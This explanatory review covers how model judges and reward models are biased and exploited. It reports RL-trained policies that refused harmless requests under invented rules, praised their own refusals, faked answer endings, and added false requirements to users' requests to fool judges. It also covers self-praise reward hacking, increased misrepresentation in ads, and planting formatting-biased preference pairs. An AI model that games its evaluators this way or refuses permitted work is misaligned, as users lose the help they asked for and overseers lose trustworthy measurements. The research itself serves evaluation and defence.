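Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark). Its 152,380 questions all have known answers, so the scores don't depend on a judge's preferences.

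| Measure | Questions | Largest component |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects |
| Instruction following | 740 | IFEval, instructions that a program can check |
| Safety | 129,090 | BBQ, questions that test for social bias |

The world knowledge score covers mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as facts. The safety score covers resisting attempts to extract harmful answers, avoiding toxic text and, in one benchmark, not knowing dangerous information. BBQ, which tests for social bias, supplies 45% of the safety questions. If every question counts equally, as the published margins of error suggest, the safety score depends heavily on BBQ results.

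### What preference tuning changed

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B models, each fine-tuned on one of three collections of example answers (Tulu, Magpie or UltraChat). They tuned each model further with DPO on about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The table gives the scores before and after DPO.

| Example answers | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
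| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points in all three models, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.5. The changes in instruction following are too small to interpret, given margins of about 3.5. The Magpie model gained 5.0 points in safety, far more than the margin of 0.3, which is an exception to the paper's title. The UltraChat row is less reliable because a second table in the paper puts that model's Arena-Hard score before DPO at 4.36 and its safety score afterward at 46.8, which would mean that safety fell.

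The loss of knowledge may be partly an artifact of the settings used to generate answers. Feuer and colleagues found that these settings can shift a model's score on LiveBench, one of the component benchmarks, by about 3%. Still, knowledge fell every time, and the results give no evidence that it improved along with the judge's score.

Comparing the Tulu and Magpie models avoids this problem, because the differences are larger. The Magpie model was worse than the Tulu model on all three measures of substance (knowledge, instruction following and safety) both before and after DPO. Yet its Arena-Hard score from the judge was about four times as high before DPO and more than three times as high after.

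Other tuning methods gave similar results. The researchers applied four of them to the UltraChat model and compared them with DPO. Of the five methods, the three with the highest Arena-Hard scores, including DPO, had the three lowest scores for both knowledge and instruction following. One method, ORPO, raised the model's Arena-Hard score without reducing its knowledge, but its safety score fell from 47.9 to 43.1.

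### Inferring what the judge values

To find out why a judge would prefer the Magpie model, Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's prompt to list five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge compared the two responses on each criterion, then gave an overall verdict. This gave every model six scores, and the researchers measured how closely each criterion's score tracked the overall score. The table averages the results for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

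| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The prompt did not say how to weigh the criteria, so Feuer and colleagues read these correlations as the judges' implicit weights. On that reading, the judges gave style the most weight and conciseness almost none, even though the prompt told them not to favor longer responses.

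But the correlation between style and the verdict doesn't show how much style influenced the verdict. A judge might form a general impression of a response and then grade every criterion to match it. Style would then correlate almost perfectly with the verdict even if it had no influence, because both would reflect the same impression. The criteria do overlap in this way. When the researchers analyzed 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, they found one dominant factor, to which correctness, completeness and style contributed about equally (0.81, 0.84 and 0.81).

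Another reason for doubt is that the judges apparently did not apply the prompt's definition of style. Under that definition, they should have favored varied, creative, conversational writing and marked down long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. The highest-scoring model in this experiment, Magpie with DPO, often wrote the kind of text they should have marked down. In one of the paper's examples, it answers a request for a chatbot with "What a fantastic idea!", fills most of a page with headings and lists, and closes by wishing the user luck. Yet this model must also have come first for style, since the style scores ranked the models in the same order as the overall scores.

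### Planting faults in good answers

Altering the answers is a better test of what a judge favors, because it shows what causes the score to change. Feuer and colleagues took the answers from Magpie with DPO, added one kind of fault throughout, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
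| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge penalized a sarcastic tone far more than factual errors. A model that scored 40 would drop to about 35 if every answer contained a factual error, but to less than 2 if its answers were sarcastic.

The faults are not equally large, though, because sarcasm affects every sentence and the error affects only one. In the paper's example, a long plan for building a chatbot includes an instruction not to normalize some data that should be normalized, which a human reader could easily miss. No people rated the altered answers, but many would presumably also prefer a polite answer with one mistake to a rude one with none. The loss from compression is harder to defend because the prompt listed conciseness as a merit, although the compressed answers also left out tips and explanations.

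The judges may well penalize the mistakes they detect but miss many others. That could explain why these results seem to conflict with the 2024 measurements of judges' preferences, in which freedom from severe errors affected GPT-4 Turbo's choices more than any difference in style seems to affect judgments here. GPT-4 Turbo had labeled those errors itself, so it could detect them. If judges do miss many mistakes, a developer could let accuracy slip with little effect on the score, as long as the mistakes were hard to detect.

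Not every sign of quality raises an answer's score. Adding genuine references to the answers cut their score by almost half, and GPT-4o mini often labeled the references unnecessary.

### How much of a verdict the criteria explain

A later study with the same lead researcher, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked at individual verdicts instead of each model's overall score. Judges again compared responses on the five criteria before giving a verdict. The researchers then fitted a regression:

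verdict = β₀ + β₁ · correctness + β₂ · completeness + β₃ · safety + β₄ · conciseness + β₅ · style + ε

The β terms are the weights of the criteria, and ε is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. A second version added squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria interact. If a judge combined its own scores in some consistent way, little should be left unexplained. The table gives the share of the variation in verdicts that neither version could explain.

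| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ 32B, with step-by-step reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ 32B, without | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, with step-by-step reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, without | 87.4–90.5% |

For DeepSeek-R1 32B without reasoning, scores on the stated criteria barely predict which response will win. The criteria also failed to measure separate qualities, since model rankings on different criteria mostly correlated above 0.93.

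The unexplained part may have causes other than a hidden taste for style. The prompt asked judges to consider which criteria mattered most for each question, so their weights could legitimately vary, and a single regression would count that variation as unexplained. The researchers also recorded a tie whenever they could not extract a judge's answer. Some of the rest is probably noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that repeating a comparison with the judge's usual randomness left on changed the verdict 13.6% of the time on average. Human verdicts are noisy too. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), human experts were less consistent with themselves than model judges were on a matched task.

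Whether the cause is noise or bias matters a great deal for a benchmark. Random noise of 1 point per verdict shrinks to less than 0.05 points in an average over 500 questions, but a preference that points the same way on every question doesn't shrink. After Arena-Hard's usual method had converted the verdicts into a ranking, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. This probably also explains the near-perfect correlation in the 2024 study. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* treats the conversion as hiding uncertainty. The conversion does remove some noise that any average should remove, but a stable ranking doesn't guarantee that the judge ranked the models by the criteria in its prompt.

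### How a reward model learns to favor formatting

Formatting is a simpler case because a program can count bold words and lists. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced a preference for formatting from the training data to the reward model and then to the policy.

They first tested existing judges on pairs of responses that were identical except for one feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emoji 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. Reward models varied more. One chose the version with emoji 97.25% of the time and another only 15%.

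To see how such a preference arises, the researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback pairs after removing every example that contained bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had bold text or a list and the rejected response was the same but without that formatting.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold | Chooses list |
|---|---|---|
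| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest share amounts to at most about 500 pairs. So few can have such a large effect because of how a reward model learns. Training minimizes

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(other) )

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. In an ordinary pair, the two responses differ in many ways, and each difference gets only part of the credit. In a planted pair they differ only in the bold text, so the model can reduce the loss only by rewarding bold text itself. With all other examples of bold text removed, nothing in the data teaches the model otherwise. Ordinary preference data would contain some counterexamples, so the same share of skewed pairs might have less effect there.

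The policy then wrote five responses to each prompt, and DPO trained it to imitate the one the reward model scored highest and avoid the one scored lowest. An extreme hypothetical case shows why this amplifies formatting. Suppose the policy uses bold text in 30% of its responses and the reward model scores responses only on whether they contain it. At least one of the five responses will contain bold text 83% of the time, so 83% of the responses the policy learns to imitate will contain it. The response it learns to avoid will contain bold text only when all five do, which happens 0.2% of the time.

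In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a Llama 3 model that already used a lot of bold text and lists used more of both after DPO. This happened even when the reward model was trained on no planted pairs, though planted pairs increased the effect. Each reward model pushed the policy toward the features it had learned to favor. The researchers also tried training in rounds, where the policy generated new responses for the reward model to rank in each round. One round on 20,000 prompts added about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and further rounds added more. PPO also added more formatting than ordinary DPO.

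Zhang and colleagues planted pairs only for bold text and lists, not for emoji. They also didn't test whether the policies' answers became more or less accurate, so this part of the work shows where the extra formatting comes from but not whether it replaced anything of value.

To remove the preference, they trained a reward model with two outputs, pushing one to follow the amount of formatting and the other to be independent of it, and aiming to keep only the reward for quality. The best version chose bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53.0%, down from 89.0% and 92.5%. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better one is known, its accuracy in four categories changed by between −1.1 and +4.6 points, so the preference for formatting had evidently contributed little to recognizing better answers. When used to rank models on AlpacaEval's prompts, a corrected reward model moved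 the Claude and GPT-4 models up and the Llama models down.

### Formatting preferences in newer judges

Soumik's 2025 markdown test also covers five subjects. As in his length test, each score is the share of choices for markdown minus the share for plain prose, with each pair shown in both orders.

| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
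| Math | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
| All | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

On the same scale, the two people who judged 30 of these pairs would score about +0.14. Each subject has only ten questions, so small differences between cells mean little, but the contrast between math and creative writing is large. Headings and numbered steps may make a technical answer easier to follow, and Soumik does not report the human choices by subject. Arena-Hard consists mostly of technical problems, where these judges favor formatting most.

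Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not eliminate it.

A judge's strong preference between texts with the same content does not necessarily dominate its ranking of models that differ in other ways. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) adjusted the Arena-Hard scores given by QwQ 32B for the judge's sensitivity to formatting. The adjusted scores were closer together but still correlated with the original ones, at 81% in one part of the paper and 88% in another. Formatting therefore seems to have exaggerated the differences between models more than it created them. However, the models varied widely in ability, and formatting could matter more among models of similar ability.

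### Should a preference benchmark predict knowledge?

Arena-Hard's designers wanted it to predict how people vote on Chatbot Arena, not how well models do on exams. A model can become more pleasant and useful to talk to without learning any new facts, and preference tuning on 60,000 pairs is unlikely to teach it many. On this view, the SOS-Bench results don't show that the judge is flawed.

The correlations Feuer and colleagues report for eight leading models partly support this objection. HELM and LiveBench are collections of questions with known answers.

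| | Chatbot Arena (people) | Arena-Hard (judge) |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| LiveBench | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Arena-Hard's correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.81, so the judge did roughly what its designers intended. Neither people's votes nor the judge's scores tracked the known-answer tests very closely. The judge's scores tracked them less closely than the votes did, but eight models are too few to establish a difference, since a correlation of 0.51 in a sample that small is compatible with any true value from about −0.3 to 0.9.

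The objection does not, however, justify how developers have used these scores. Feuer and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training methods and datasets, and eight relied solely on model judges in their main text. Several papers in this field cited such scores as evidence of better reasoning, more accurate answers or less harm. The Magpie model shows why those claims need separate evidence. It gained 22.8 points on Arena-Hard and 5.0 on safety, but had no clear gain in following instructions and lost 1.8 points on knowledge. Arena-Hard's standard judge prompt also includes an instruction to identify and correct mistakes, so a user could reasonably expect its scores to reflect accuracy.

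The rise in these models' Arena-Hard scores is inflation if the scores are taken as a measure of knowledge. It may not be inflation if they are taken as a measure of human preference, but nobody asked people to compare the models' answers from before and after DPO. Human voters also respond to formatting, so they may have liked the later answers better. Settling the question would take a blind comparison of the Magpie model's two sets of answers to the Arena-Hard prompts, with some raters checking the facts and others choosing the answer they prefer.

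## A small model that matched frontier models' scores by training against a judge

Feuer and colleagues used DPO with a fixed set of preference pairs. Reinforcement learning gives a judge more influence, because the model keeps writing new responses during training and the judge grades every one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model came within two points of o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models in spring 2025, on both parts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, largely by writing text that misled the judge.

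### A gold standard in place of people

To observe reward hacking as it develops, researchers have to grade the policy repeatedly during training, which is expensive if people do the grading. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold standard" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models to predict its labels, then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. At any point in training, they could compare a policy's score from the smaller model with its score from the gold standard.

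The gold standard's score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues described it with the formula

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The terms α and β describe how quickly the score climbs and how quickly the gains erode. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β lets training go further before the score falls. In their experiments, β shrank as the smaller reward models grew.

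Liu and colleagues repeated this design with judges that can reason. Their gold standard is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to imitate it on about 164,000 examples. Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well, then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

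1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where ŝ is the judge's score and s is the gold standard's. An exact match earns 1 and the largest possible error earns 0.

Three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) then trained on these judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and a method called GRPO compares them with one another:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

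Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that seven responses score 5 and one scores 9. The average is 5.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.32, so the response that scored 9 has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. If even one response in eight contains something the judge overrates, training strongly reinforces it.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges

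Most policies trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually earned that judge's maximum score of 9. Their scores from the gold standard rose at first and then collapsed. This happened with every size of judge, although larger ones delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak. Liu and colleagues also penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point, but none of the four penalty strengths they tried prevented the collapse.

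With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores kept rising. The gold standard's score climbed slowly at first, then much faster from some point between steps 700 and 1,000. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy.

Some reasoning judges still led to reward hacking. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, it was less severe than with the judge's non-reasoning counterpart. It also occurred with 4B and 8B judges that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Longer reasoning gave better results. An 8B judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning per verdict gave worse results than one that wrote about 200, and one that wrote nearly 1,000 gave the best results.

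Judging by these curves alone, a developer would conclude that a well-trained reasoning judge is safe to optimize against.

### Scores on Arena-Hard

Liu and colleagues then tested the Llama policy on the second version of Arena-Hard, which has 250 creative writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, with most of the hard prompts in software and mathematics. The judge was GPT-4.1, and the reference models were Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts. The main scores use style control, a statistical correction that removes the estimated effect of length and formatting.

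| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Creative, no style control | Hard, no style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% | 89.3% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with pointwise judge | 89.6% | 39.1% | 85.6% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% | 85.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% | 88.8% | 70.1% |
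| o4-mini, high effort | 79.8% | 81.2% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% | 8.2% | 31.8% | 8.7% |

The pointwise judge was the 4B reasoning model. The pairwise judge was an 8B reasoning model that compared the responses in a group with each other, and each response's reward was the fraction of its comparisons that it won. Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long, so Liu and colleagues tried it only on a small scale.

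The results don't include scores for Llama 3.1 8B before this training. Nemotron, a tuned version of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, provides a rough comparison, and both trained policies scored far above it.

Style control did not remove the inflation. It lowered the pairwise-trained policy's score by 8 to 11 points, but that policy still nearly matched o3, and it raised the pointwise-trained policy's score by 4 to 5 points. Style control corrects only for length and formatting, so it does not account for false statements about what the user asked.

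The high scores also show that the policy's strategy transferred to a different judging setup. Its training judges had imitated gpt-oss-120b, while Arena-Hard uses GPT-4.1, different prompts and, in the pointwise case, a different way of judging. However, the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

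### What the policies wrote

The Llama policy trained with the pointwise judge learned to refuse ordinary, harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and praise its refusal as correct. Before the praise, it added text to make the answer appear to have already ended.

The judging prompt already included a warning against answers crafted to earn a high score and an instruction to give them very low marks. Liu and colleagues revised the prompt to target this specific pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. In one judgment they published, the model treated the invented rule as real in its reasoning and concluded that refusing was the right response.

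The policy trained with the pairwise judge used a related strategy. It added requirements to the user's request that its own answer met but the competing answer might not, and it repeatedly praised itself. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own.

Both policies therefore subverted the judging procedure rather than just tuning answers to a judge's preferences. Researchers deliberately created the earlier constant output that scored well on AlpacaEval to cheat the benchmark, but here a fairly weak model arrived at the deception through trial and error, without anyone designing it. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their formulas might fail once policies could actively manipulate a judge, which they thought the models of the time were too weak to do.

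The strategy may have worked on the gold-standard judge because the judges used in training had learned to imitate its reasoning, including its weaknesses. Answers that misled those judges would then tend to mislead the gold standard too. This would explain why policies trained against judges that hadn't learned this reasoning scored well only with their own judge. Liu and colleagues conclude more favorably from the same comparison that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning makes the judge more effective. Both could be true, since a judge that imitates the gold standard more closely is better at reproducing both its good and bad verdicts.

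Liu and colleagues collected no human ratings, but this matters less than usual for the refusals, because someone who asks for an essay gets nothing from a refusal based on an invented rule. They inspected 100 of the pointwise-trained policy's outputs and found the strategy used consistently. If those were a random sample and all 100 used it, then at least 97% of the policy's outputs on similar prompts probably did too. This is strong evidence that the policy's rising score from gpt-oss-120b was inflated.

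The inspection does not establish what win rate people would have given either policy on Arena-Hard. The uncertainty is greater for the pairwise-trained policy, whose answers at least partly addressed the task alongside the false requirements. Its 86.2% on hard prompts is hardly credible as a measure of quality for a model of this size, but without human ratings nobody can say how much of that score reflects the quality of the answers. A useful test would remove the added requirements and self-praise, then have people and GPT-4.1 judge what remained.

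### Why agreement on a fixed test set misled

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 existing responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table sorts the judges by agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Result of training policies against it |
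|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Gold standard's score kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Smaller gains |
| 8B, reasoning not copied | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Gold standard's score kept rising |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Reward hacking |

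The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet only the policies trained against the 4B judge kept scoring higher under the gold standard. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt, gave the 14B judge the highest agreement but did not stop the reward hacking. With 738 examples, differences of 2 points may be partly noise. But judges with almost the same agreement led to opposite results, so a developer could not have used agreement to choose between them.

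One reason is that a test set contains few of the responses that a judge badly overrates. If there is one such response in 1,000, a sample of 738 has a 48% chance of containing none, and a single one would barely change the average. Liu and colleagues' training used at least 1,024 responses at every step, so the policy would soon write one, and training would then make similar responses more common.

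Measuring agreement also can't detect errors that the judge shares with the gold standard. The 4B judge agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b even on refusals that both should have scored lower, so passing the test this way didn't help users.

Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence for the opposite, that reward models with equal error on held-out data are equally robust to optimization. Their reward models differed only in size and amount of training data, whereas Liu and colleagues' judges also differed in whether and how they reasoned. Held-out accuracy may be a better guide among judges of the same kind. Among the three 8B judges with copied reasoning, for instance, higher agreement went with better results.

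Mathematics allows a firmer test because correct answers can replace the gold standard. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems, using judges that were given the solution but not the correct answer. Wang measured each judge's initial accuracy by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

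| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 33% → 21% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 33% → 2% |

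With the weakest judge, the policy ended up getting almost every problem wrong while the judge accepted almost every answer. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy finished at 32%, so the training method alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained about 5 points from the direct reward, but no judge raised either policy's average accuracy by more than 4 points.

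In this experiment, a judge's initial accuracy was a useful but rough guide to how deeply a policy would exploit it. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Three of the judges in the table began by accepting 27% or 28% of wrong answers and ended by accepting between 76% and 89%.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also found that agreement helped separate a weak judge from a strong one. They trained a Qwen2.5 7B policy on medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a rubric. GPT-4o mini agreed with a panel of three newer models on 76% to 83% of criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92%. On medical questions, the researchers measured how many of the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit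 were rejected by the whole panel. That share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b.

In this experiment gpt-oss-120b held up well, though it had accepted invented rules when it served as the gold standard in Liu and colleagues' study. The task may explain the difference, because a refusal can seem appropriate to a judge giving one overall grade but cannot easily satisfy a criterion that requires a specific medical fact. Together, these studies suggest that low agreement is a good reason to reject a judge, but high agreement is weak evidence that the judge will remain reliable when a model is optimized against it.

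### Reward hacking in other training runs

No direct replication of Liu and colleagues' experiment seems to have appeared by early October 2026, but other groups have reported parts of the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not produce this divergence. On science questions, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak.

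Yang and colleagues reduced the reward hacking by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no one criterion always counted toward the reward. With about half the criteria removed, the average score Claude gave late in the science training was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% with the full rubric. That was still 16 points below its peak, so the method slowed the reward hacking but did not stop it.

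Another experiment offers a possible reason why Liu and colleagues' policies took so long to find their strategy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 · b

Here b is 1 if the response contains a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. On instruction-following tasks, a Qwen3 4B policy began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116, but began exploiting one for self-praise only at about step 478. Early in training, self-praise was more common in poor answers than in good ones, so learning to answer well did not encourage it. Refusals of harmless requests are presumably also more common in poor answers at first, which would fit the late rise in Liu and colleagues' curves. If so, a short trial run could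 miss the problem.

The self-praise policy also got worse in a way that its Arena-Hard score did not reflect. Its score on a separate test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while its Arena-Hard score went from 10.3 to 10.5. A policy trained without the planted bias improved to 33.3 on the instruction-following test but dropped to 8.5 on Arena-Hard. In medical training, however, the self-praise bonus lowered both kinds of score, so Arena-Hard can sometimes detect this damage.

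Using several judges may not solve the problem either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 policies on their own judgments of mathematics answers, in a setting that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting wrong answers, and training directly against the panel did not remove the weakness.

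Even a judge that applies its rubric accurately can reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained their medical policy with gpt-oss-120b, a panel following the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. No people compared the two sets of answers, so the panel's preferences, perhaps for brevity, may explain some of the reversal.

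## When people reward the same qualities as the judge

In the experiments so far, a judge's score often rose without a matching rise in human ratings or accuracy. But people sometimes prefer the same responses as the judge. The clearest example is *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), in which El and Zou trained models to write ads that simulated customers liked, then tested the ads on real people.

### Training on simulated customers

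El and Zou trained language models to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. In the sales task, the model reads a description of an electronics product from Amazon and writes two one-paragraph pitches, with instructions to stay true to the description. Twenty simulated customers each choose one pitch. GPT-4o mini plays every customer, using short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The customers are model judges making pairwise comparisons, but they are told to pick what their character would buy rather than the better text.

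The simpler of two training methods keeps the pitch that most customers chose and makes the model more likely to write it:

loss₁ = −E[ log π(m | a) ]

Here a is the product description, m is the winning pitch together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and π is the probability the model gives to that text. The other method, called text feedback, also trains the model to predict each customer's comments on the two pitches:

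loss₂ = loss₁ − E[ Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂) ]

where tᵢ is the comment from customer i, and m₁ and m₂ are the two pitches.

On products not used in training, Llama 3.1 8B trained with text feedback beat its untrained version in 55.9% of the simulated comparisons. El and Zou then recruited 40 people through Prolific, a website for paid survey work, showed them pairs of pitches for 49 products, and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. After the researchers excluded two people who failed attention checks, the trained model's pitches won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The gain over an even split was 5.9 points with the judge and 6.2 points with people, so there was no sign of inflation.

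The match is less exact than it looks. El and Zou treated the 925 choices as independent, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points. But about 19 people judged each pair, so one unusually good or bad pitch affects many choices. If the true standard deviation of the trained model's vote share across products were 15 points, the margin would be about 5 points. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. People probably did prefer the trained model's pitches, but the true difference between their gain and the judge's could be several points.

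The optimization was also mild. The model chose between only two pitches per product and trained on the winners once, whereas Liu and colleagues trained their policies for up to 1,200 steps before some learned to deceive their judges. El and Zou's result does not show that people would still agree with the simulated customers after much longer training.

### What happened to truthfulness

El and Zou had GPT-4o check the pitches for misrepresentation, meaning claims that might count as deceptive under US consumer law. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although there was no mention of silicone in the product description. The rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14%.

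That is about three more pitches in a thousand, which may be noise. In three runs of the check, the rates were 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% for the untrained model, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% for the trained one, so the whole increase comes from one run.

Other versions of the experiment give clearer but mixed evidence. In some, the simulated audience had demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city) instead of biographies. For social media posts, the check was for numbers that were not in the source article. All results in this table are for text feedback.

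| Model and task | Audience | Win rate against untrained model | Misrepresentation or unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | Biographies | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Llama, sales | Demographic profiles | 57.1% | 2.44% → 3.58% |
| Qwen3 8B, social media | Biographies | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | Biographies | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

With demographic profiles, every run of the check on the trained Llama gave a higher rate than any run on the untrained one. Qwen's unsupported numbers nearly tripled, while Llama's became less common even as its posts won more often. El and Zou conclude that competing for an audience's approval erodes truthfulness. Their results support this for some combinations of model, task and audience, but people rated only the pitches in the first row.

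Those people saw the two pitches without the original product description, so they could not have penalized an invented feature. A false claim about silicone would have looked like a useful detail. Their votes are good evidence that the pitches were more persuasive, but not that the pitches gave buyers better information.

### Gains in correct answers

A judge's preferences can also lead to more correct answers. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* describes a method that has a judge compare answers written under different instructions, keeps the instructions that win most often, and writes new variations on them. The researchers used only the judge's preferences to choose instructions for 16 sets of reasoning problems, then measured accuracy. On 13 sets, the method was more accurate than the alternatives that also chose instructions without using correct answers.

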